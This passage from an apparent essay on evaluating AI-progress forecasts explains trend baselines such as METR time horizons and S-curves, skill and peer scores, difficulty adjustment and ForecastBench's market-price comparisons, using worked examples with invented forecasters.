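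Subtracting a straight-line trend can also remove too much. If a slow natural swing warms the North Atlantic during most of the record, the fitted line will include some of that warming, and a model that predicted it will lose credit. Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues note that removing a linear trend can introduce errors, which their split avoids.

The same thing can happen with AI revenue. Suppose a company earns $1bn, $3bn, $9bn and $27bn in four successive years. The best-fitting straight line leaves residuals of 3.6, −2.8, −5.2 and 4.4. A forecaster who knew only that revenue triples every year would have the same residuals, and so a perfect residual correlation. Subtracting a curve that triples each year would instead leave residuals of zero.

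### Adapting the test to AI forecasts

With a trend forecast in place of the uninitialized runs, an evaluator could apply a similar test to AI. The following adaptation is a proposal, not an established method. For each question, the evaluator records the outcome O, the forecast F, and a trend forecast T that uses only information available when F was made. She then fits a line through the departures from trend:

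O − T = a + b(F − T)

The slope b measures how much the outcome differed from the trend for each point by which the forecaster differed from it. If b is 1, her departures from the trend were the right size on average. If b is 0.5, she was right about the direction but exaggerated the size by a factor of two. A slope near zero means her departures carried no information, and a negative slope means they tended to go the wrong way. The intercept a is the average difference between the outcome and the trend on questions where her forecast matched the trend.

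A slope above 1 means a forecaster's predictions varied too little. Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in hindcasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern in the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. The predicted swings were far too small but had a correlation of 0.52 with the observed ones. The hindcasts scored poorly on a measure based on the size of errors, although they contained useful information.

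The slope has another interpretation, which becomes clear when the equation is rearranged:

O = a + bF + (1 − b)T

So b is the weight the forecast should get when it is averaged with the trend. Economists use forecast-encompassing tests to compare rival forecasts in this way. One forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing useful to the first. If b is 0, the trend encompasses the forecast, and if b is 1, the forecast encompasses the trend. If b is 0.4, each contains useful information that the other lacks, and the best average gives the forecast a weight of 40%.

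In 1974, Granger and Newbold were considering a related approach, which was to explain each economic series as far as possible from its own past and then look for relationships between the residuals. Until a better procedure was available, they recommended using changes instead of levels. For AI, that would mean subtracting only the latest known value, which wouldn't remove enough of the trend. Some measures rise quickly every year and others slowly, so Anna's predicted gains would still correlate with the actual ones.

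Once the evaluator subtracts the trend forecast from Anna's, her departures are all zero, so the evaluator cannot fit a line to them and she neither passes nor fails the test.

To compare questions in different units, the evaluator can divide each departure from the trend by the typical size of past departures for that measure. For quantities that grow by a roughly constant percentage, such as revenue, she can take logarithms first.

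Noise in the estimated trend can cause a bias like the one caused by noise in the uninitialized average. If T is 10 points too low on one question, both O − T and F − T are 10 points too high, so the forecaster appears to have predicted a departure from the trend that is only an error in T. The evaluator could estimate the trend twice, from separate halves of the past results, and subtract one estimate from the outcomes and the other from the forecasts. This prevents random errors in the trend from creating agreement, but it also adds noise to F − T, which pulls the slope towards zero.

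Splitting the data does not help if the trend has the wrong shape. Suppose progress on some benchmarks has recently sped up, and the evaluator fits a straight line through five years of scores. A forecaster who extends only the last year's growth will depart from that line in the right direction and may pass the test, although she only extended a different trend. A pass therefore shows only that a forecaster knew something T left out, so its value depends heavily on the choice of T, which the next section discusses.

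### Common and question-specific departures

The climate test follows one quantity over dozens of start dates. A forecasting record on AI more often has many questions about the same year or two, and their outcomes can all depart from the trend together. For example, a new training method might raise scores on every benchmark.

For questions covering the same period, each departure can be written as

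O − T = c + q

where c is the common departure, estimated as the average over all the questions, and q is the question-specific departure. If c is 4 points and a benchmark finishes 10 points above its trend, its q is 6.

The evaluator can split the forecaster's departures in the same way. If the evaluator then fits the line to questions from a single period, the intercept absorbs the common departure, and the slope depends only on the question-specific departures. A forecaster therefore can't get a good slope just by foreseeing that AI as a whole would speed up, and has to predict which measures would move further from their trends than others.

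In the following invented example, Carla and Daniel each forecast the best score on eight benchmarks at the end of the year.

| Question | Trend (T) | Outcome (O) | Carla | Daniel | O − T | Carla − T | Daniel − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 46 | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| 2 | 62 | 60 | 62 | 67 | −2 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | 55 | 63 | 56 | 57 | +8 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | 71 | 71 | 66 | 72 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
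| 5 | 30 | 36 | 33 | 35 | +6 | +3 | +5 |
| 6 | 48 | 50 | 41 | 55 | +2 | −7 | +7 |
| 7 | 66 | 78 | 72 | 69 | +12 | +6 | +3 |
| 8 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 83 | −4 | −2 | +3 |
| Average | 56.5 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 60.5 | +4 | 0 | +4 |

Both forecasters miss by an average of 5.0 points, slightly better than the trend's 5.5. Carla's forecasts have a correlation of 0.97 with the outcomes and Daniel's have 0.92. The trend forecast has 0.94, because it already separates high-scoring benchmarks from low-scoring ones. We can't tell much from these figures about what either forecaster knew.

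Only Carla passes the test on departures from the shared trend. She forecast above the trend on questions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the four with the largest positive departures. Her slope is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.37 (p = 0.04). Daniel's slope is 0.2, with a standard error of 1.15, so there is no sign that he knew which benchmarks would do best.

Carla's intercept is 4 because she missed the common departure completely. Her forecasts were no higher than the trend on average, while the outcomes were 4 points above it. Adding 4 points to each of her forecasts would have reduced her average error from 5.0 to 3.25.

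Daniel got the common departure exactly right. If the evaluator forced the line through zero instead of fitting an intercept, his slope would rise from 0.2 to 0.85, almost as high as Carla's, only because he was optimistic in a year when most scores ended above their trends. He may understand what drives overall AI progress, or he may be optimistic every year. To tell which, the evaluator must compare his average departure with the common one over several years, because each year provides only one data point. If scores end the next year 4 points below trend on average and Daniel's forecasts are again 4 points above it, his forecasts will be 8 points too high on average.

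Carla's pass is also weaker evidence of skill if some of the questions are related, because her p-value is calculated as if the eight question-specific departures were independent. If questions 1, 5 and 7 were all about programming, a single correct judgment about programming could account for most of her slope.

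## Choosing the trend that forecasters of AI must beat

An evaluator who wants to subtract the shared trend must first decide what the trend is. There are usually several reasonable choices, and they can differ from each other by more than the forecasters do, so the same forecast can beat one trend and lose to another.

### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

A forecast of no change needs only the latest known value, but a straight line also requires choosing a rate. Anna's rate of two points a month on SWE-bench Verified worked for 2025 but gave an impossible score for 2026.

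A benchmark with a ceiling needs a trend that flattens near the top. The usual choice is an S-shaped logistic curve, under which the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) grow by the same factor every year. Anna's line implies a score of 31% at the end of 2023 and 55% a year later, so the odds rose from 0.45 (31/69) to 1.22 (55/45), a factor of 2.7. Another year at this rate brings the odds to 3.3, which is a score of 77%. The straight line gave 79% and the outcome was 80.9%, so the choice of trend made little difference for 2025. It makes a large difference for 2026, because the S-curve starting from 80.9% reaches 92%, about 13 points below the straight line.

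The evaluator must also choose how high to set the ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that errors in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. If the ceiling were 87%, the share of problems that at least one model has solved in Epoch AI's runs, the same method would forecast 85%. Ben's guess of 88% would then be a forecast of faster progress than the trend, whereas under the higher ceiling it is a forecast of slower progress.

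### METR's time horizon

Some measures have no ceiling in principle. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and ran 13 models on the same tasks, about eight times each. For each model they fitted the curve

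P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, its horizon was only about 15 minutes.

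The horizons of the leading models since 2019 lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so growth has been roughly exponential. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A linear trend fitted poorly, and so did a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date. They could not rule out an S-curve, because its early part looks like an exponential. The data showed no sign of growth leveling off, so they could not be used to predict when or whether it would.

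The trend also depends on which models are fitted, and the same paper reports several results. Models from 2023 onwards, without the shortest tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days. Models from 2024 alone gave 104 days, and an earlier fit to 2024 models that left out the shortest tasks gave about three months. Kwa and colleagues warned that extrapolating from the earlier fits would not be robust because the results are so sensitive to the period chosen.

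### One forecast against six trends

Suppose that at the end of March 2025, after METR had published this paper, Elena predicted that the longest time horizon of any model released by 24 November would be 250 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November, had the longest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with a larger set of tasks, puts its time horizon at 320 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60.

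The two releases were 273 days apart, so a trend forecast multiplies 60 minutes by 2^(273/d), where d is the doubling time in days. With a doubling time of 212 days, the factor is 2.44, which gives 147 minutes. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the table gives misses in doublings, so a miss of 1 means the forecast was half or twice the outcome.

| Trend | Published | Doubling time (days) | Forecast (minutes) | Miss (doublings) |
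|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | March 2025 | – | 60 | 2.42 |
| Models since 2019 | March 2025 | 212 | 147 | 1.13 |
| Models since 2023, without the shortest tasks | March 2025 | 191 | 162 | 0.99 |
| Models from 2024 | March 2025 | 104 | 370 | 0.21 |
| Models since 2023 | January 2026 | 130.8 | 255 | 0.33 |
| Models since 2024 | January 2026 | 88.6 | 508 | 0.67 |

Elena missed by 0.36 doublings. She did far better than METR's main trend, slightly worse than the 131-day trend and clearly worse than the trend through the 2024 models. An evaluator could make her look skilled or unskilled by choosing which one of these comparisons to report.

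The choice of trend also determines whether her forecast was above or below it. Her forecast was 103 minutes above the 212-day trend and the outcome was higher still, so she seems to have foreseen faster progress than that trend implied. But her forecast was 5 minutes below the 131-day trend while the outcome was 65 minutes above it, so relative to that trend she seems to have adjusted in the wrong direction.

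The outcome is itself an estimate, and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. This range includes Elena's forecast and the values from all three faster trends, but from neither slower one. Much of the uncertainty is common to all models, because a task set that happens to be easy raises every model's measured horizon. The growth between two models is therefore more certain than either model's horizon.

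A single release can also decide the comparison. Without Opus 4.5, the highest value on METR's original tasks would have been 173 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 212-day trend, starting from the 59 minutes METR first published, gives 144 minutes, which would have been a good forecast.

### Only what was known at the time

The last two trends in the table are not a fair test of Elena, because METR fitted both to data that included Opus 4.5, the outcome she was trying to predict. Nobody could have used either rate in March 2025, so losing to one of them is no evidence of what she should have known. Even with Opus 4.5 in the data, the 88.6-day trend overshot, because the horizon doubled only about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, more slowly than METR's average rate since 2024.

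A fair baseline uses only results published by the date of the forecast, which can be well after a model's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, says that some models may not be measured for a while and others may never be. An evaluator who reconstructs an old baseline from a current table of release dates will therefore include some information that forecasters did not have.

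Hindsight can affect the choice of baseline even when every candidate trend was public at the time of the forecast. The 104-day rate now looks like the best of those in the March 2025 paper, but Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only six models. Their central estimate from the long-run trend was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in late 2029. Their extrapolation of the 2024–2025 trend gave an even chance of that happening in 2027 or early 2028. Elena could reasonably have preferred either trend, so an evaluator who now picks the faster one because it came closer is using the outcome to choose the baseline.

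### An index built from many benchmarks

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get close to the maximum score. A trend fitted to one benchmark is then too short to say much about the long run. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many short series into a long one by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark on the same scale:

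score(m, b) = σ(αb(Cm − Db))

Here Cm is the capability of model m, Db is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αb is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score σ(1.3), or 79%. GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, should score 39%.

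The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, because the scale depends on models sharing benchmarks. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o share one benchmark, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a harder one, the method can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5. Since only differences between capabilities and difficulties affect the predicted scores, the researchers had to fix a zero point, and they used WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark.

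The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI applies the same method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. Cotra forecast the value of this index for the end of 2026.

The researchers also found that a model's capability, C, predicts its time horizon fairly well. The formula for the horizon in minutes is exp(3.69C − 4.58), so a capability gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. A trend drawn through the index late in 2025 therefore implied much faster growth in horizons than METR's doubling time of 212 days.

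A single number can't show differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models score higher on SWE-bench Verified than would be expected from their overall capability, and lower on GeoBench, which tests work with images. If most of a forecaster's questions are about programming, the index may be a worse baseline than the trends on programming benchmarks. The index is also harder to interpret than a time horizon, because its units don't correspond to anything outside the benchmarks.

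The researchers tested a straight line through the index as a forecast by extending the trend from the start of September 2024 over the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. To make the test as hard as possible, the researchers had chosen a start date just before these models arrived.

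A small miss in such a difficult period is a good result for a simple method, and it suggests that a forecaster has to do quite well to beat it. But this result comes from only one start date. A strict hindcast must also estimate the capability scores using only results published before the start date, because each new benchmark result can change the scores of older models.

### Breaks in the trend

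When the same researchers allowed the line to bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. One-year forecasts from the two slopes differ by 0.34 units, about a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The evidence for the bend is weaker than the size of the change suggests. The researchers tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had set the threshold for detection at a doubling of the slope, and the slope in the real data increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of that threshold.

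METR's data provide some support, but it isn't independent, because the two series share many models. In March 2025, the doubling time for the 2024 models was 104 days. After METR added models from the rest of 2025, the doubling time since 2024 on the original tasks was still 109 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats METR's January 2026 figures as confirmation of a speed-up that was speculative when it rested on six data points. That seems right for 2025, because the faster pace continued in models that were not in the original estimate.

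It is less clear how long the pace will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it might come from training models to take many actions in sequence towards a goal. Such training could keep speeding up progress, or it could give a one-time gain that ends once developers have made the easy improvements. The LessWrong post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) still put the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, almost the same as METR's January figure of 131. But an average over three years would be slow to show a recent change.

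A baseline fitted to a short period adapts quickly to a real break, but it also follows noise. One fitted to a long period is less affected by noise but adapts slowly. In simulations with moderate noise, a doubling in the speed of progress took two to three months to show up in the index. A forecaster in May 2024 therefore had little chance of seeing the April break in the data. If she predicted faster growth anyway, she should get credit, but she would lose it if the evaluator used the later slope of 0.689 as the baseline.

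### Revised and saturated measures

The trend can also change when the way of measuring it changes. For its January 2026 update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR considers the new tasks better but believes their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

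The revision to GPT-5's horizon amounts to 0.63 doublings, or about 83 days of growth at the 131-day rate. A forecaster who started from 138 minutes and predicted the growth after GPT-5 perfectly would still miss by that much if the evaluator took the outcome from the new version. The starting value and the outcome should therefore come from the same version, even if only the old version's growth rate was available. In Elena's case the version makes little difference, because the horizon grew by a factor of 5.2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and 5.3 on the new ones.

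Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

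This affects the choice of trend because, in METR's original figures, the time horizons of the leading models rose from about 6 minutes to 39 during 2024, mostly within the flat stretch. Some of the fast doubling that year may reflect the scale more than the models. A careful forecaster in March 2025 might have had good reason to distrust the 104-day rate, although horizons kept growing almost as fast afterwards, on the harder part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

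Time horizons can also reach a practical ceiling, since METR needs tasks that the best models often fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR measured human times for only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates. On an ordinary benchmark, saturation makes scores flatten even if models are still improving. A forecaster who predicted a slowdown in AI would then look right because the benchmark had too few hard problems left.

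### Fixing the baseline in advance

The simplest protection against choosing a convenient trend is to write down the rule for choosing it before the outcome is known. The rule should specify the measure and its version, the models to include, the shape of the curve and the period to fit, for example all record-setting models from the previous three years. It should also specify whether the forecast starts from the latest value or from the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-run line, so a forecast that started from the line would have been below 147 minutes.

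It is too late to do this for forecasts that people have already made. An evaluator can instead apply one rule to every forecast date, so that she cannot pick a favorable period for each. She could also use the trend that a prominent source was publishing at the time, which for Elena would be 212 days.

The baseline also needs an uncertainty band. If the evaluator gives it a single number but scores full distributions with the CRPS, a forecaster can beat it just by spreading out its forecast. METR's interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, implies a time horizon of 128 to 181 minutes in November 2025, but the outcome was 320 minutes. The interval covers uncertainty about the past trend, while Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty about the future to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

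Past errors give a more realistic band. The evaluator applies the same rule at many earlier dates, using only the data available at each, and records the size of each error. If 80% of nine-month forecasts had been within a factor of two, the 80% band around 147 minutes would run from about 73 to 293. This band is rough because there are so few record-setting models and the forecast periods overlap, but it allows for the kind of change that has happened before.

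Because no single trend is clearly correct, the evaluator should report several side by side, such as no change, a long-run trend and a recent one. Elena beats the first two and loses to the recent trend of 104 days. She expected faster progress than the long-run trend, but METR's paper had already reported a possible acceleration, so her forecast does not show that she knew more than a careful reader of that paper.

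The same choice affects forecasts for the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher starts from a record of about five hours and calculates that the 2019–2025 trend leads to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Over the same twelve months, METR's rate since 2023 gives about 35 hours and its rate since 2024 about 87. All three rates were public by the end of January. A forecast of 30 hours is above the first trend but below the other two. Within a month, the researcher considered their own forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Since the task set was already close to its limit, question writers should also say in advance how they will settle the question if METR can't measure the best model reliably.

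## Scores measured against a reference forecast

Elena's forecast allowed one comparison on one measure, but judging a longer record requires a score that combines many. Meteorologists divide a forecaster's error by the baseline's error, while forecasting platforms usually compare forecasters with each other or adjust for the difficulty of the questions. These methods remove different things from the raw score, but none removes the gain from being optimistic about everything in a year when AI progressed unusually fast.

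### The skill score

The standard formula is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and negative for a worse one. In the 2025 survey, the median revenue forecast missed by $14.4bn and the trend forecast by $16.3bn, so the median's skill score against the trend was 1 − 14.4/16.3, or 0.12. Its score was 0.44 against a forecast of no change, which missed by $25.7bn. Squaring the errors first, as the Brier score does, raises the score against the trend to 0.22. Readers therefore need to know both the baseline and the measure of error to interpret a skill score.

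The units cancel in the division, so an evaluator can compare skill on revenue with skill on a benchmark. But the ratio becomes erratic when the baseline is nearly right. On SWE-bench Verified, Anna's straight-line trend forecast missed by only 1.9 points and the survey's median by 7.1, which gives the median a skill score of −2.7. The average of the median's scores on revenue and SWE-bench Verified is −1.3, mostly because the trend forecast was so accurate on SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator can largely avoid this problem by putting the errors on a common scale and adding them up across all questions before dividing.

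Dividing the scores question by question also gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Suppose the trend forecast gives an event a 90% chance, and a forecaster believes the chance is 50%. The trend's Brier score will be 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so an error of a given size lowers her skill score 81 times as much if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't. She would maximize her expected skill score by reporting 98.8%.

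Subtracting the baseline's score keeps a proper score proper, because the forecaster's report cannot change the amount subtracted. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, uses differences instead of ratios for this reason and because ratios are unreliable in small samples. It also notes that if all forecasters answer the same questions, the ranking does not change, because the same total is subtracted from everyone. Subtracting Anna's score can show how many forecasters beat the trend, but it cannot move a knowledgeable forecaster above a lucky one who scored better.

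### Peer scores

Metaculus compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. It starts from a logarithmic score, which Mantic's *Background* gives as

baseline score = 100 × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and q is the probability from a uniform guess, 50% on a yes-or-no question. The peer score is the forecaster's baseline score minus the average baseline score of everyone on that question.

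Suppose three people give an event 60%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. Their baseline scores are 26.3, 0 and −32.2, with an average of −2.0. Subtracting that average from each gives peer scores of 28.3, 2.0 and −30.2, which add up to zero apart from rounding. If the event was hard for everyone to foresee, all three baseline scores are lower, and subtracting the average removes the shared loss.

The peer score also removes the baseline, because replacing the 50% with any other reference probability would change all three baseline scores by the same amount, and that change would cancel when they are compared. Suppose the trend forecast had given this event 80%. The person who said 60% would still have a peer score of 28.3, even though she scored 100 × log₂(0.8/0.6), or 41.5 points, below the trend. If a group expects a slowdown that doesn't come, its least pessimistic member can have an excellent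 peer score without ever beating Anna.

A peer score also depends on who else takes part. Metaculus entered a simple system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in its quarterly tournaments for AI systems and changed it only slightly over the year. The system finished 4th in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its rank probably fell because stronger competitors had entered, not because its forecasting had become worse.

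### Adjusting for difficult questions

A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster answers. A forecaster who knows only how often a type of event happens can expect to score 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a set with 50 questions of each kind, on which this forecaster would average about 0.15. Perfect forecasts on the rare-event questions would improve the average only to 0.125, while a modest improvement on the even-odds questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, would bring it to about 0.10.

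Peer scores allow for difficulty only by comparing people on the same question. To compare people who answered different questions, an evaluator can estimate how difficult each question was. A common approach is a two-way model, which fits one effect for each forecaster and one for each question:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The difficulty-adjusted score is the Brier score minus the question effect, plus the average question effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same idea to compare AI models that took different tests. *An IRT forecasting model* applies it to people who choose which events to forecast, and also estimates expertise and difficulty together.

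Suppose Farid scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, while Grace scores 0.20 on question 2 and 0.40 on question 3. Farid's average is better, 0.20 against 0.30. But Grace scored 0.10 better on the only question they both answered, so the model gives Farid an effect of 0.05 and Grace −0.05. The question effects are then 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, which average 0.25. Subtracting each question's effect and adding back the average gives adjusted scores of 0.30 for Farid and 0.20 for Grace, reversing their order. The reversal depends entirely on question 2, so if Grace was merely lucky there, the adjustment makes the comparison worse.

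### Why a bullish forecaster keeps the credit

A question effect is the same for every forecaster who answers the question, so it can remove the difficulty they shared but not the advantage of those who leaned in the direction that turned out to be right.

Suppose Ines and Hugo each estimate the probability that each of ten AI benchmarks will finish the year above its trend forecast. Ines knows only the trend and says 50% for each. Hugo is optimistic about AI and says 70% for each. Neither has any idea which benchmarks will do best.

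| Year | Benchmarks above trend | Hugo's Brier score | Ines's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 2 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the fast year, the two-way model estimates an effect of −0.04 for Hugo and 0.04 for Ines. The gap between them is 0.08, the same as before the adjustment, because they answered the same questions. Hugo's peer scores are positive on average, and his skill score against the trend is 1 − 0.17/0.25, or 0.32. If he stops forecasting after that year, he keeps these scores. Over both years, his average is 0.29, which is worse than Ines's.

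The regression on departures from the trend gives Hugo no credit for his fast year, because he departed from the trend by the same 20 points on every question.

Records on general subjects can contain a similar bias. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No", so a forecaster who shaded every answer towards "No" would have scored better on most of them. The same habit would have helped less on the main site, where about 70% resolve "No".

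### How ForecastBench uses a market price

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well AI systems and people forecast politics, economics, sport and many other subjects. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built it for the Forecasting Research Institute and used only questions about the future, so that no AI system could have seen the answers during training. The human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with consistently accurate records in earlier tournaments, who took part in July 2024.

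A new round now has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from datasets, for example by asking whether a country will have more riots than usual next month. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. (Some of the platforms, such as Metaculus, have no trading and provide an average of users' forecasts instead, which ForecastBench treats in the same way.)

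On the main leaderboard, participants see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Like the shared trend in forecasts of AI, this price is often accurate and available to everyone, and participants can copy it without knowing anything about the question.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a two-way model like the one above for dataset questions. For market questions, it uses the market's Brier score to measure difficulty. The adjusted score on a market question is therefore the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, which directly measures skill relative to the market price.

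The institute then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define this Brier Index as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster has an index of 100. On a single question, the index falls in proportion to the absolute error. This rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty, so the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that it was, but withdrew the claim in March 2026. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the average score it is calculated from, and the incentive to exaggerate becomes small over hundreds of questions.

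Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the market scores from the institute's public code and data. On the 57 resolved market questions from the superforecasters' round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market price on the day the forecasts were due, a difference of −0.0173. Adding this difference to the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6.

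The institute tested its adjustment in simulations, where researchers set each forecaster's true skill and so know it. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This is good evidence that the adjustment helps when forecasters answer questions of unequal difficulty. However, the scenarios Dominus describes vary the mix of questions, so they provide little evidence about how the adjustment performs in a year when most outcomes surprise everyone in the same direction.

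The market's error is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Across 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's squared error was higher by 0.1, the average participant's was higher by only about 0.067. A participant who got questions on which the market did badly would therefore look better than they were. This hardly matters for the superforecasters, since correcting for their mix of questions changes their score of −0.0173 by only 0.0006.

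### The score for copying the price

A participant who submitted the due-date price on every question would have an adjusted difference of zero, which converts to an index of 72.26 at the average difficulty of August 2026. But the price that participants see is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so copying it would give an index of 70.93.

| Forecast | Brier score minus due-date price's | Brier Index, August 2026 |
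|---|---|---|
| Cassi, the best AI system named | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, repeatedly resampling each entry's questions to see how much its result depended on luck. Because some entries would appear to beat the market by chance in so many tests, Dominus used a correction that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the reported findings. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

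The test compares these entries with the due-date price, which reflected ten more days of news than the price they were shown. Dominus describes them as losing to the older price, but some of the 442 may have done no worse than that price. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries had an index above 70.93, although that count does not account for luck. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference for these entries because their developers may give them search tools. That is reasonable for a system that looks up current prices, but less so for one that can see only the question and the old price.

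Before the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who had been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it topped the same leaderboard. Many of the same questions probably contributed to both the July ranking and the August p-value, so any luck that raised Cassi's ranking would also lower its p-value.

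The superforecasters' lead over the market also depends on the date of the reference price. On 56 of their market questions, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* gives a Brier score of 0.087 for their median and 0.131 for the price. The paper appears to use the older price, whereas Dominus's figure of 0.100 is for the newer one. The superforecasters led the older price by about 0.044 and the newer one by about 0.017. Karger and colleagues allowed ten days to collect human forecasts, so some of the larger lead probably came from news that arrived during that period, as o3's announcement did during the 2025 AI survey.

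The institute also runs some models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that their typical index is 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, but someone who saw only the 68.1 might think these models were fairly good forecasters. Organizers of surveys on AI progress could help readers avoid the same mistake by publishing the trend forecast's score beside the participants' scores. A trend forecast should usually be easier to beat than a market price because it can't respond to news.

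### Worse than the price but still useful

A forecast that scores worse than the market price can still improve on that price when the two are averaged, just as a forecast can add to the trend. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one AI forecasting system, considers the system's value this way.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measures what a participant's forecast adds to the market price. It first fits a model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the forecast and records the gain in the logarithmic score. Adding even a useless forecast improves the fit a little, which biases the gain upward by about 1/(2N) on N questions. The preprint subtracts this bias, which is about 0.01 with 50 questions.

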